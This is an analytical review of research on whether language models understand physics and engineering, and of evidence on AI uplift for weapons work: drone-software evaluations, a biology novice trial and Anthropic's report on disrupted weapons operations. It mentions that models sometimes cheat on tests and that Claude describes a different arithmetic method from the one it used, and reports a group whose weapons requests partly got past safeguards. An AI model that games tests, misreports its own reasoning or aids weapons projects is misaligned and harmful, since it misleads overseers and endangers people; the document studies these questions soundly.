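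Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on each planet. A model that already used Newton's law should learn this easily.

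The model predicted the forces in our solar system poorly. The researchers repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. They got a different wrong formula for each of five samples. In one formula, the force depended only on a mass, so a planet's distance from its sun made no difference. The search found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

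A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could work out the force from its positions alone. To allow for this in the search for formulas, the researchers gave the model the true force at two points on each test orbit. Only the distance varies along an orbit, so a model that knew the law could have worked out the force at the other points.

This failure matters for engineering because the orbits were familiar and only the question was new. Engineers often need to know something that nobody recorded in the data. Imagine a heavy lamp that hangs on a long cable and swings gently in a draught. A program could predict the lamp's position by continuing the pattern of earlier swings, without ever calculating the pull on the cable. But an engineer needs to know the pull to choose a cable. If W is the lamp's weight and θ is the greatest angle of the swing, the pull at the lowest point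 is

T = W(3 − 2 cos θ)

For swings of 10°, the pull on the cable is only 3% more than the weight, so a program that assumed the two were equal would seem accurate. At 60° the pull is twice the weight, and a cable chosen by that program might break. More data on gentle swings would do little to reveal the mistake.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the set-up of the orbit study caused much of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The tokens themselves don't show which intervals are close together, so the model has to learn this from training. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly even after 20 billion tokens, so it could hardly have calculated distances accurately. Language models also receive numbers as tokens, so they could have a similar difficulty,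 though they can avoid some of it by running code.

Using exact coordinates on a simpler set of orbits, Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions the model could see. When it could see 100, its internal state encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999). The reason is that, over a short time Δt,

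next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

With two positions, a model can't fit an ellipse reliably, so it has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force.

A transformer trained to predict can learn to represent Newtonian forces. But Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they did not show that the model used this representation. The model that fitted ellipses also predicted positions more accurately, because it was less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one with the less useful representation of the physics.

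Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force test to three general-purpose models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received the positions and ten true force values, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. This suggests that the models had learned the law but failed to recognise where it applied. Five solar systems are also too few to establish much, and newer models might do better.

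The same team's Othello results are more encouraging. They gave transformers extra training to identify which colour had more discs on the board. One that had already learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. Learning to predict moves had therefore helped with a new question, even though other tests suggested that the model tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

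### Grading understanding by mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz propose three levels of understanding, each tied to a kind of internal mechanism. At the first level, conceptual understanding, a model has an internal feature that connects the different ways one thing can appear. For example, the same feature might respond to a drawing of a beam, the word "beam" and the German word "Balken". At the second level, understanding the state of the world, a model links such features into facts and tracks changes, as the Othello model does when discs change colour. At the third level, principled understanding, a model replaces many memorised facts with one compact mechanism that produces them all. A model might qualify if it calculated the bending moments of beams internally using wL²/8, but not if it had only memorised them for thousands of beams.

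On this scale, the random-walk taxi model reaches roughly the second level for Manhattan. The transformer in the orbit study fails at the third level for gravitation. Beckmann and Queloz think this grading is more informative than asking whether AI understands, yes or no. They also think models differ from people in their mixture of mechanisms, and the Othello model's late-game shortcuts are an example of this.

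A critic might say that a pocket calculator also has a compact mechanism that covers every sum, and nobody thinks it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that each level of understanding builds on the one below, and that a calculator has no concept of the things it adds. The levels are also poor guides to reliability. The random-walk taxi model has an accurate map and still makes illegal turns, so an engineer would have to know that a model both contains the right mechanism and uses it consistently.

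### From small models to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from small models that researchers built for one purpose. The largest taxi model had 1.5 billion parameters and the orbit model had 109 million, and neither was trained on natural language. Researchers know the true board, map or law in each case, so they can compare it with what they find inside the model. Even a small model can refute a general claim by providing a counterexample. The Othello model refutes the claim that next-token prediction can produce only surface statistics, while the orbit model shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a grasp of the underlying law.

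A single counterexample doesn't show what is typical, though, and large language models differ from these small ones in ways that could help or hurt. Their training data includes Newton's law, worked examples of it and accounts of its misuse, so they don't need to rediscover it from positions. But a model can have learned a law and still use a shortcut where the law is needed. A test of GPT-4 in Vafa and colleagues' taxi paper shows how this might appear in a model's answers. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues settled the answer. But when two different sets of clues left exactly the same seatings possible, it often treated them differently, scoring only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

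The line-break study is the strongest evidence here about a large commercial model, because it combines a detailed mechanism with interventions. But it covers only one skill in one model, and ordinary text gave the model a lot of practice at that skill. Stress calculations are rarer in ordinary text and have more steps, so the same model might do them by a sound method, a shortcut or a mixture of both. Until researchers trace such calculations too, the best test for a shortcut is to change the problem so that a familiar pattern no longer gives the right answer but a correct method still does, as with the lamp that swings to 60°.

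## Controlled tests of engineering work by models

Changing the lamp's swing from 10° to 60° is a behavioural test, which judges a model only by its answers. Success on new, randomly varied problems is evidence that the model isn't just recalling answers, because it can't recall an answer that nobody has written down. Such success doesn't show whether the model experiences anything, since Goldstein and Stanovsky's imaginary chatbot Z would pass every such test, seemingly without experiencing anything.

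Testing a model on new problems does not rule out a shortcut that works on all of them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a version of GPT-2 trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It did so reliably, but it relied on actors' names, some of which appeared mostly in favourable reviews. When researchers swapped the names, the model's classification often flipped. New reviews from the same collection would not have exposed the shortcut, because they mention the same actors. A good test therefore also varies the details a shortcut might depend on.

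Failure is hard to interpret too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes competence, an underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Human participants also often get instructions and practice trials that models don't get. Queloz and Beckmann add that cruder mechanisms in a model can override a sound one. In one study, amplifying the reliable mechanisms inside models raised their accuracy at balancing brackets from about zero to nearly 100%. An engineer who needs a correct answer gets no benefit from a mechanism that is overridden. But hidden ability matters for predictions about future models, because a better prompt or further training might bring it out.

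### Knowing a definition and using it

GPT-4o failed to complete a rhyme scheme that it had just explained. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. The paper defines a keystone as a set of questions that only a person who understands a concept could answer without a mistake. A model has Potemkin understanding if it passes a keystone but still misapplies the concept. Asking for a definition can serve as a keystone, because a person who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the poem wrong.

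The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on concepts the models had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of a concept, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When asked to judge whether something was an example, their reported failure rate was 55%, on a scale where random guessing would score 100%. This means they got about 28% of these questions wrong.

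*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this scaling confusing. The essay halves all three figures, but Mancoridis and colleagues say they scaled only the figure for judging examples. The essay also objects that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions for an exam and then can't apply them, so some of the 40% may be failures that people share. This gap is serious because the study's main claim is that models misunderstand in ways that people don't. Still, the essay's writer guesses that people would do better than the models and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

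Models trained to reason before answering did better on one of the study's measures. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example of a concept and later to judge whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini about 1.5% of the time. But when the models wrote, answered and graded their own follow-up questions, o3-mini contradicted itself in about a third of cases and GPT-4o in just under a quarter.

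Nobody seems to have repeated the study on the leading models of 2026. Related tests suggest that the gap between describing and doing has narrowed in some newer models but not disappeared. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) gave two small OpenAI models problems about competing sellers in a market. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out in only 1 of 135. In its best condition, the newer GPT-5-mini described and carried out correct strategies equally often, 26% of the time. The paper's figures also show that the model still described a correct strategy but failed to follow it in 15% of cases, although the paper says the equal rates close the gap.

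The size of the gap also depends on the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested freely downloadable models on stories about what people know. On one set of stories, a Llama model identified a character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying that knowledge. On another set, the gaps were below 9 percentage points.

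Queloz and Beckmann think that a model contains many parallel mechanisms, and that those that explain a concept may differ from those that apply it. They consider "Potemkin" the wrong image because it implies that there is nothing behind the façade. For instance, Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When someone asks how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the one. That method is sound and gives the same correct answer, but Claude did not use it. A model's explanation of how it calculated a stress figure is therefore weak evidence of the method it used, and a colleague should check the figure independently.

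### Recent results in mathematics and physics

Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Readers don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. The result counts against LeCun's argument that small errors must ruin long answers.

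However, Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Claude knew that a proof existed. The task also suits a system that makes mistakes, because the checker rejects every invalid step. No program can check the measured strength of a bridge's steel in this way.

In physics, ordinary exam problems no longer distinguish well between the best models. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) compared three generations of models and found that one in the second generation scored over 98% in quantum mechanics. Models did not reach that level in classical mechanics until the third generation. The earlier models' mistakes sometimes looked like recall. In one relativity problem, they used a standard formula where the question required its inverse, probably because textbooks print the standard version far more often.

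*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) argues that no test based on real physics can settle whether a model is doing physics, because its answers depend so heavily on its training data. It therefore proposes testing models in worlds with invented laws. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) similarly uses simulated worlds, where models must design experiments and revise their hypotheses. The strongest of 11 models passed only about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed where the explanation involved something hidden, such as an unknown kind of particle or an extra dimension.

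Passing half of the worlds is hard to explain as recall, since the models could not have read the answers. But the model that predicted movements most accurately did not explain them best, and it gained less from extra rounds of experiments. The orbit study found a similar split between prediction and explanation. *DiscoverPhysics* used another language model to grade the explanations, and it dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover newer models.

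### Anthropic's tests of drone software

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published the most direct test of weapons engineering in September 2026. Anthropic had already found people misusing Claude for such work, and the team wanted to measure how far models can do a job that used to need scarce specialists. It tested four Anthropic models and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

Each model received a written brief and had to write flight software for a small simulated drone. It then launched the drone in the simulator, received the outcome and the kind of records an engineer would collect from a test flight, edited its program and tried again. It had no internet access, no human help and no complete solution to copy. In the strike test, the software had to steer the drone into a vehicle. Each model ran five trials in each of nine settings of varying difficulty, with twelve launches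 per trial, for a total of 540 launches. The starting conditions varied randomly between launches, so a program written for one exact scenario would have failed on the others. All the models faced the same set of random scenarios.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, hit the vehicle in 20% of its launches, and the weakest, Claude Sonnet 5, in 0.7%. A second test, in which the drone had to drop a payload within five metres of a target, gave higher scores:

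| Model | Strike test, easiest setting | Strike test, all settings | Payload test, easiest setting | Payload test, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 20% | Nearly 100% | 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 13% | 92% | 4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 10% | Nearly 100% | 7% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 83% | Almost 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0.7% | 92% | Almost 0% |

Every model scored close to zero in the hardest settings of the strike test, and the models' scores differed little in the easiest payload setting. Sonnet 5 scored 92% in that easiest setting and almost nothing in the hardest, so a good result on a simple version of a task is weak evidence of ability on a difficult one.

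The strike rate includes the launches that a model used to find its mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often the finished program would hit. A model that missed with its first six launches and hit with five of the last six would score 42%, although its later versions hit 83% of the time. The 540 launches also aren't independent, because the launches in a trial use successive versions of one program and a single bug can spoil many of them. Each setting had only five trials. Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference between 20% and 0.7%, but it might explain the difference between the two Mythos models.

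In a third test, the models had twelve flights to develop navigation software, which then had to guide the drone to its destination on five flights the models had not seen. Without interference, software from four of the five models usually stopped the drone within a metre or two of the destination. When satellite navigation failed on the way, Opus 5's software still brought the drone within five metres on about a third of its flights, but no model succeeded in the hardest setting.

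These results are strong evidence against the claim that a next-word predictor can only repeat text. To score, a model had to write a working program for conditions that changed on every launch. The models may well have recalled general methods from their training text, but human engineers also learn theirs from books and colleagues. The tests measured whether models could apply and correct knowledge, two parts of functional understanding, but not whether they could explain what they had done.

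The drone tests have no human baseline, so we don't know whether an engineer with twelve launches and no internet would have hit the vehicle more often than Opus 5. For a separate test of locating photographs, the team used results from skilled players of a geography game as a rough comparison. Anthropic also says that it did not measure uplift directly, so we can't tell from the scores how much a particular group would gain.

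Anthropic designed the tasks, ran the tests and scored its own models. It has an interest in its models appearing capable, and it uses the results to argue for protecting democracies' lead in AI chips. But it also reported many failures, and most companies would find skill at weapons software awkward to advertise. Having an outside group repeat the tests would provide better evidence than guessing at motives. That group would also have to check that no model had cheated, as models sometimes do on tests.

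The team acknowledges that the tests took place only in simulation but gives two reasons to take them seriously. Its colleagues had already found real people using models for such work, so the argument that a threat exists doesn't depend on the simulations. The tests also distinguish weak models from strong ones, and the team expects further progress on them to carry over to real systems.

The first reason is fair, but we can't confirm from recorded misuse that the scores predict how the software would perform on a real drone. The second is weaker than it sounds because a test can rank consistently without predicting real performance. For example, a driving simulator might rank learners consistently, but we could still learn little from it about how they drive on ice.

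Anthropic also calls its results "a floor rather than a ceiling", because a real user would have internet access, ready-made software and human partners who could spot mistakes. This is reasonable for simulated tasks, where extra help is unlikely to make the results worse. But the scores don't set a minimum for performance on real hardware, where the same program might do worse than in the simulator. They don't set a minimum for uplift either, since a team that could already write the software might gain little from the model.

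### The simulation gap

Every scenario comes from the same simulator, so randomly changing the starting conditions doesn't close the gap between simulation and reality. If the simulated wind is too smooth, it is too smooth in all 540 launches. In Anthropic's tests, the camera images were much simpler than real ones, which made some of the work easier. But some real drones have better equipment than the simulated one, so the simulated task could be easier or harder than the real one.

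Searching for the best design in a simulator can widen the gap between simulated and real performance. Suppose a program tries 1,000 bridge designs that are all equally strong, and the simulator's estimates of their strength have random errors with a standard deviation of 5%. The design with the highest estimate will typically look about 16% stronger than average because the program has selected the largest error, but once built it will be no stronger than the others. This effect grows as the program tries more designs, unless someone tests a few of them on real structures.

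A study of amateur rockets shows both the value of such searching and the need for caution. Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, gave models two design tasks in a simulator, modelled on a student competition. The rocket had to reach a set altitude in the first task and land near a chosen point in the second. One person with several years' experience of similar competitions attempted the same tasks, with ten tries. Simonds then used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on the simulator's scores. The table gives the best score out of 100:

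| | Altitude task | Landing task |
|---|---|---|
| Best general-purpose model | 75.7 | 71.8 |
| Human | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 80.0 | 95.6 |

The general-purpose models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, began well on the altitude task. Claude 3.7's first design scored 63, compared with 44 for the human's. But the human reached 76.6 by the fifth attempt, while Claude levelled off just below that score even with 30 attempts. All the models received the results of their designs, but only the small model's parameters changed in response. That model started out much worse, but its average score on the landing task rose from about 2 to 94.

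Simonds also argues that the general-purpose models learned from feedback, because repeated revision produced better designs than picking the best of ten separate attempts. The comparison is uneven, however, because the revision scores are the best of three runs and so had more chances to be high.

The comparison with the human is also uneven. Simonds estimates that the small model needed about 3,000 simulated designs to overtake a person who had ten, and that person was a single student-level expert rather than a professional. The results show that reinforcement learning can turn a weak language model into a very good optimiser for a task with a reliable automatic score. But the reported scores come from the same two tasks the model trained on, so they don't show that it could design a different kind of rocket or a bridge.

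The simulated results also don't show how a real rocket would behave. The best simulated landing was 12 metres from a point more than 5 kilometres away, an error of about 0.2% of the distance. According to Simonds, comparisons with real flights have found that the simulator's predictions of peak altitude are off by up to 2%. Altitude and landing position are different quantities, but a simulator with errors of that size can't justify confidence in a result ten times as precise. The simulator also omits many of the ways a built rocket differs from its drawings.

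### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with physical work in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence.

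Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models made no measurable difference to the main result, but the trial could not rule out a large effect. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

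Other measures suggest a modest benefit. More people succeeded at growing cells with models (69%) than without (55%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

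Computer-based work gave a clearer result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%, an increase to about three and a half times the original level. The paper's figure of "4.16×" more accurate is a ratio of odds. On one set of long virology tasks, however, the group without models scored slightly higher.

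### Why software and hands-on work may differ

A model can write and run a program, but in the laboratory it could only advise someone else, who had to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can spot and discard a wrong suggestion, while novices may not realise it is wrong. The people who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Four in ten participants never sent a model a photograph of their work, so the model had only what these beginners thought to describe.

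Software also gives faster and cheaper feedback than lab work. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 49% for three attempts and 93% for twelve. Someone can run a program twelve times in an afternoon and use its error messages to find faults, but growing cells takes days, and a failed culture produces no such messages.

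The novices may also have lacked tacit knowledge that the models could not supply. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach sterile technique, or how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, better than text does.

But the models seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes a good deal of manual skill, and they often failed at a task that depended on analysing genetic sequences, which is work with text. They gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and people with models asked for the correct materials about as often as people without. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so the mid-2025 results are a poor guide to how much a late-2026 model would help with the written part of laboratory work. The results are probably a better guide to the manual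 part, which depends more on the novice.

The trial involved biology and beginners, so it doesn't show how much a model would help an experienced machinist build a weapon. But it suggests that help with one stage of a project doesn't necessarily carry over to the next.

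## Recorded uses of AI in weapons development

The biology trial compared people with and without a model, but its participants were beginners doing set tasks. There are also records of people using models on actual weapons, but nobody repeated those projects without the model for comparison. The most detailed records come from Anthropic, which looks for customers who break its rules, and from the United States government, which publicises some of its own projects.

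### Six operations that Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of them concern conventional weapons. In four, people used Claude to develop weapons or the software that directs them. In the other two, they used it to buy goods or gather intelligence.

| Users, according to Anthropic | Aim | What they used Claude for | Furthest stage that Anthropic reports |
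|---|---|---|---|
| A group in northern Yemen | A guided rocket and two more ambitious missiles | Writing flight software and running simulations | One test firing, which apparently failed |
| Someone in China, probably linked to a defence manufacturer | A system to stop torpedoes | A specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the software | Documents and partial software |
| A small freelance team in Russia | A swarm of armed drones | Writing and testing the core software | Tests in simulation and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
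| A defence researcher in China | Planning how to suppress an opponent's radars and air defences | A planning program of about 16 modules | The program's 12th version |
| A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | Finding suppliers, drafting tenders and comparing prices | Orders, at least one of which the user described as shipped |
| A defence intelligence writer in China | Information on foreign directed-energy weapons, such as microwave weapons | Searching public sources and drafting briefings | Briefings, including a 23-page report for leaders |

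In the past, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators uncovered this kind of work, mostly from recovered hardware and public sources. They could take a missile apart but had to infer how its builders had designed it. Anthropic can read what the builders asked Claude, but says it saw only a limited part of the Yemen group's programme. It is also unsure who some of the users were, and could not tie the torpedo work to a particular organisation or verify the Russian freelancers' claims that state bodies had funded them. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's reading of the conversations because it published only summaries.

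The Yemen group came closest to running a whole weapons project. Besides the guided rocket, it was working on two other missiles, one with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. Its members ran several copies of Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs. One copy wrote code, another did research, and a third reviewed the code, while the people set the goals and assigned the tasks. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests.

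Having one copy of a model check another's work is a sensible way to stop small errors from accumulating. But two copies of the same model probably share many mistaken beliefs, and the reviewing copy will miss errors that come from the beliefs they share. A test firing is a much stricter check. After the group's rocket apparently failed, its members returned to Claude within hours to work out why.

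That conversation might have been the report's best evidence about functional understanding, because explaining an unexpected failure means applying general knowledge to a new case and perhaps correcting one's own earlier work. But Anthropic doesn't report what Claude answered, whether the answer was right, or what caused the failure. The test counts against Claude's work if the software was at fault, but it isn't evidence about the software if the cause was a badly made part.

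The torpedo project mostly produced documents. After each draft of the proposal, the user told Claude to play a hostile expert reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next draft. Anthropic believes this shortened the usual cycle of human review, and it may have. A long proposal can be persuasive and still be bad engineering, and Anthropic doesn't say whether any naval engineer approved this one.

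Working software is better evidence than a proposal, because a program that makes no sense usually won't run. The Russian freelancers got their software to run in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real boards. They designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision, but the design doesn't show that the drones could do either. *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (Schneier, 2026) relays Daniel Miessler's summary that the weapons cases generally don't establish that anyone used the products on a battlefield.

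The Chinese planning program ranked targets and calculated how well jamming would work against them. Partway through the work, the researcher changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The program is harder to assess because armed forces keep many of the figures for their equipment secret, so it could run without errors and still rank the targets wrongly.

Neither of the last two cases involved much engineering. The Moscow procurement manager used Claude and browser automation to collect prices for roughly 40 items per tender, which would otherwise have taken a clerk a lot of time. One of his contracts was for a hospital. Anthropic says each request in this case looked mundane by itself. That makes such work hard to detect. It also means a model can help a weapons programme without knowing any physics, because these programmes also need clerical work.

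### Whether students could have done it

In the discussion on Schneier's security blog, Clive Robinson called the Yemen work a second-year undergraduate project. He also pointed out that university rocket clubs already build control systems from cheap electronics, and that anyone can practise on fairly realistic space-flight games. He wrote a basic orbital mechanics program in the mid-1970s.

Of the first three replies to the post, one warned that a society that forgets its soul will end up guided by its machines, one asked how anyone in Yemen could reach Claude, and one worried that Anthropic reads the code its customers write. None made the next-word argument or doubted that Claude could do the work. Three comments are a small sample, but they suggest that people who follow computer security may have moved on to other objections.

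The student rocket clubs are good evidence that nobody needs AI to write flight software for a small rocket, but weaker evidence about a missile meant to fly 2,000 kilometres, which is far beyond their abilities. Anthropic does not indicate that the group made much progress towards that missile, though, so Robinson can fairly ignore it.

But a student group project takes several people much of a year, usually with a supervisor who has seen the common mistakes before, and an armed group in northern Yemen may not have such people to spare. If the group could easily have hired two competent programmers, Claude saved it some wages, but otherwise Claude may have made the software possible. Robinson's examples show that people in general didn't need AI, but they don't show how much difference it made to this group.

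### Why a case report can't measure uplift

In the cyberattack section of its report, Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and says it judges this by speed, scale and depth. In two of the weapons cases, a heading about uplift introduces diagrams that map the users' work onto the stages of the engineering V. The diagrams show where people used Claude but do not compare their work with work done without it.

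A case report can't show what a team would have achieved without the model. Suppose a team finishes its flight software in four months with a model's help. The model saved one month if the team would otherwise have taken five, and eight months if it would have taken a year. If the team would otherwise have given up, it has the software only because of the model. The team's conversations with the model could be identical in all three cases.

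Even a large reduction in software development time may not speed up the project. If the same team needed ten months to build the rocket and wrote the software in the meantime, cutting the software work from eight months to four would not bring the first launch forward. If the rocket took only three months to build, the same cut would bring the launch forward by four months. Anthropic could not see the Yemen group's workshop, so it could hardly have known which situation the group was in.

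The size of the uplift also depends on which result is measured. Under Anthropic's definition, which counts harm, the uplift in the Yemen case may so far be zero, because the rocket apparently failed and Anthropic has no evidence of a fielded weapon. Measured by what the group achieved, the uplift could be several months of skilled labour. Both figures would be correct, and a reader who sees only the word "uplift" could easily confuse them.

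The meaning of "without the model" is also unclear. The Chinese researcher who planned attacks on air defences ran another model on an internal network alongside Claude. If that model could have done nearly as well alone, Claude contributed little, even though AI contributed a lot. The choice of model can matter, since a freely downloadable model did much worse than the best Claude in Anthropic's simulated drone tests. The Yemen group had built simulation tools that run offline without Claude, so banning its accounts did not take those tools away.

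The six cases are also not a fair sample. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found, which would tend to make misuse look more impressive than it usually is. But it could only pick from what it had detected. Robinson, commenting on Schneier's later post, thinks the report covers only a small part of the misuse. Anthropic writes that in biology, users who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated, so the most skilled groups may be missing. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows how large they are. We also don't know how many people tried to use Claude for a weapon, got useless answers and left.

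Anthropic sometimes estimates uplift from conversations. In one of its biology cases, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with two of the company's weaker models. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical, partly because it knew from tests that those models couldn't do expert-level biology. Such tests are a reasonable way to set a rough upper limit on what a model contributed. They work less well for a capable model, because the limit is high and the estimate depends on how much of the work the users could have done themselves.

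The best evidence that Claude was useful in the weapons cases is probably that people kept using it. The Yemen group continued although the safeguards blocked many of its requests, and the Chinese researcher went through 12 versions of one program. People seldom go to that much trouble for a tool that doesn't help them, but they can overrate a tool, particularly one that produces pages of plausible code within minutes. Their persistence is therefore better evidence that Claude contributed than of how much it contributed.

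All six cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no weapons work on its Mythos-class models, so the cases provide little evidence about what the strongest systems could add.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Some governments openly use AI in weapons work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which developed the first atomic bombs, announced in August 2025 that its supercomputer Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. Researchers at the two other American nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. o3 is a language model, the kind of system the "next word predictor" argument is about.

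The announcement says much more about plans than about results. It says Venado will help researchers study how plutonium ages and guard against biological threats. It adds that the national laboratories regularly use OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications", but doesn't describe what any of them achieved. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three laboratories, published nearly the same text (NNSA, 2025). In it, the agency's acting head, Teresa Robbins, said the agency was applying AI to diagnostic data, experiment design and facility operations. She did not say that this AI included language models, and other kinds of AI are well suited to all three tasks.

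The announcement shows that the laboratories adopted a language model, but not that the model contributed to their work. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), which draws on a reporter's visit the following January, adds a little evidence. It describes scientists who increasingly rely on AI for their most ambitious research and who say that it approaches hard problems in unexpected ways. Their impressions may be biased because they like the tools, but they can tell whether an answer about their own field is good.

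Most of them tended not to see anything mysterious in it. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run and maintain the laboratory's particle accelerator, told Vox, "It's just more math." Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, said the laboratory is not building Skynet, the machine intelligence in the *Terminator* films, though outsiders imagine it is.

Scheinker's remark, like "it just predicts the next word", makes the mechanism sound ordinary. But he also finds AI extraordinarily useful, and he rightly sees no conflict between the two opinions. The simulations that physicists use to study nuclear weapons are also just mathematics, and they are still useful. However, his remark is evidence about AI in general rather than language models in particular. Running an accelerator means adjusting many settings in response to measurements, and Vox doesn't say that he uses a language model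 for it.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and use AI on them. The Department of Energy leads the programme and, according to Vox, announced $320 million for it and wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

The department published 26 challenges for the programme. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that seven of them focus on nuclear weapons and national security. Three of the seven are about threats from outside:

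- detecting and responding to a nuclear or radiological attack
- tracing radioactive material to its source
- spotting signs that such material is going somewhere it shouldn't

The other four concern the American arsenal. AI would search records of old weapons tests, some of which exist only as handwritten notes or film. It would also schedule and steer experiments, help with safety planning at hazardous sites, and speed up the handover from weapons designers to manufacturers.

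The article doesn't say which of these plans would use language models. A language model might do well at searching handwritten notes and passing documents between two groups of engineers. Combining readings from radiation sensors sounds more like a job for specialised software, perhaps with a language model to summarise the output. These are still plans, so they aren't yet evidence that AI contributed anything.

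Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, told Scientific American that "AI is just another way of doing computers", and that since computers can help with everything in weapons, AI can too. He also warned that many people wrongly treat AI as an oracle that can tell them the truth. The two remarks are compatible, because a weapons laboratory can get a lot of use out of a fallible program if its staff check the output.

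### Aires Tide

The Genesis Mission's first product was Aires Tide, a test vehicle that NNSA presented in June 2026. It is a measuring instrument, not a weapon. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, it records the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) reports that the laboratories developed it with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing, and dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah in two successful flight tests that May.

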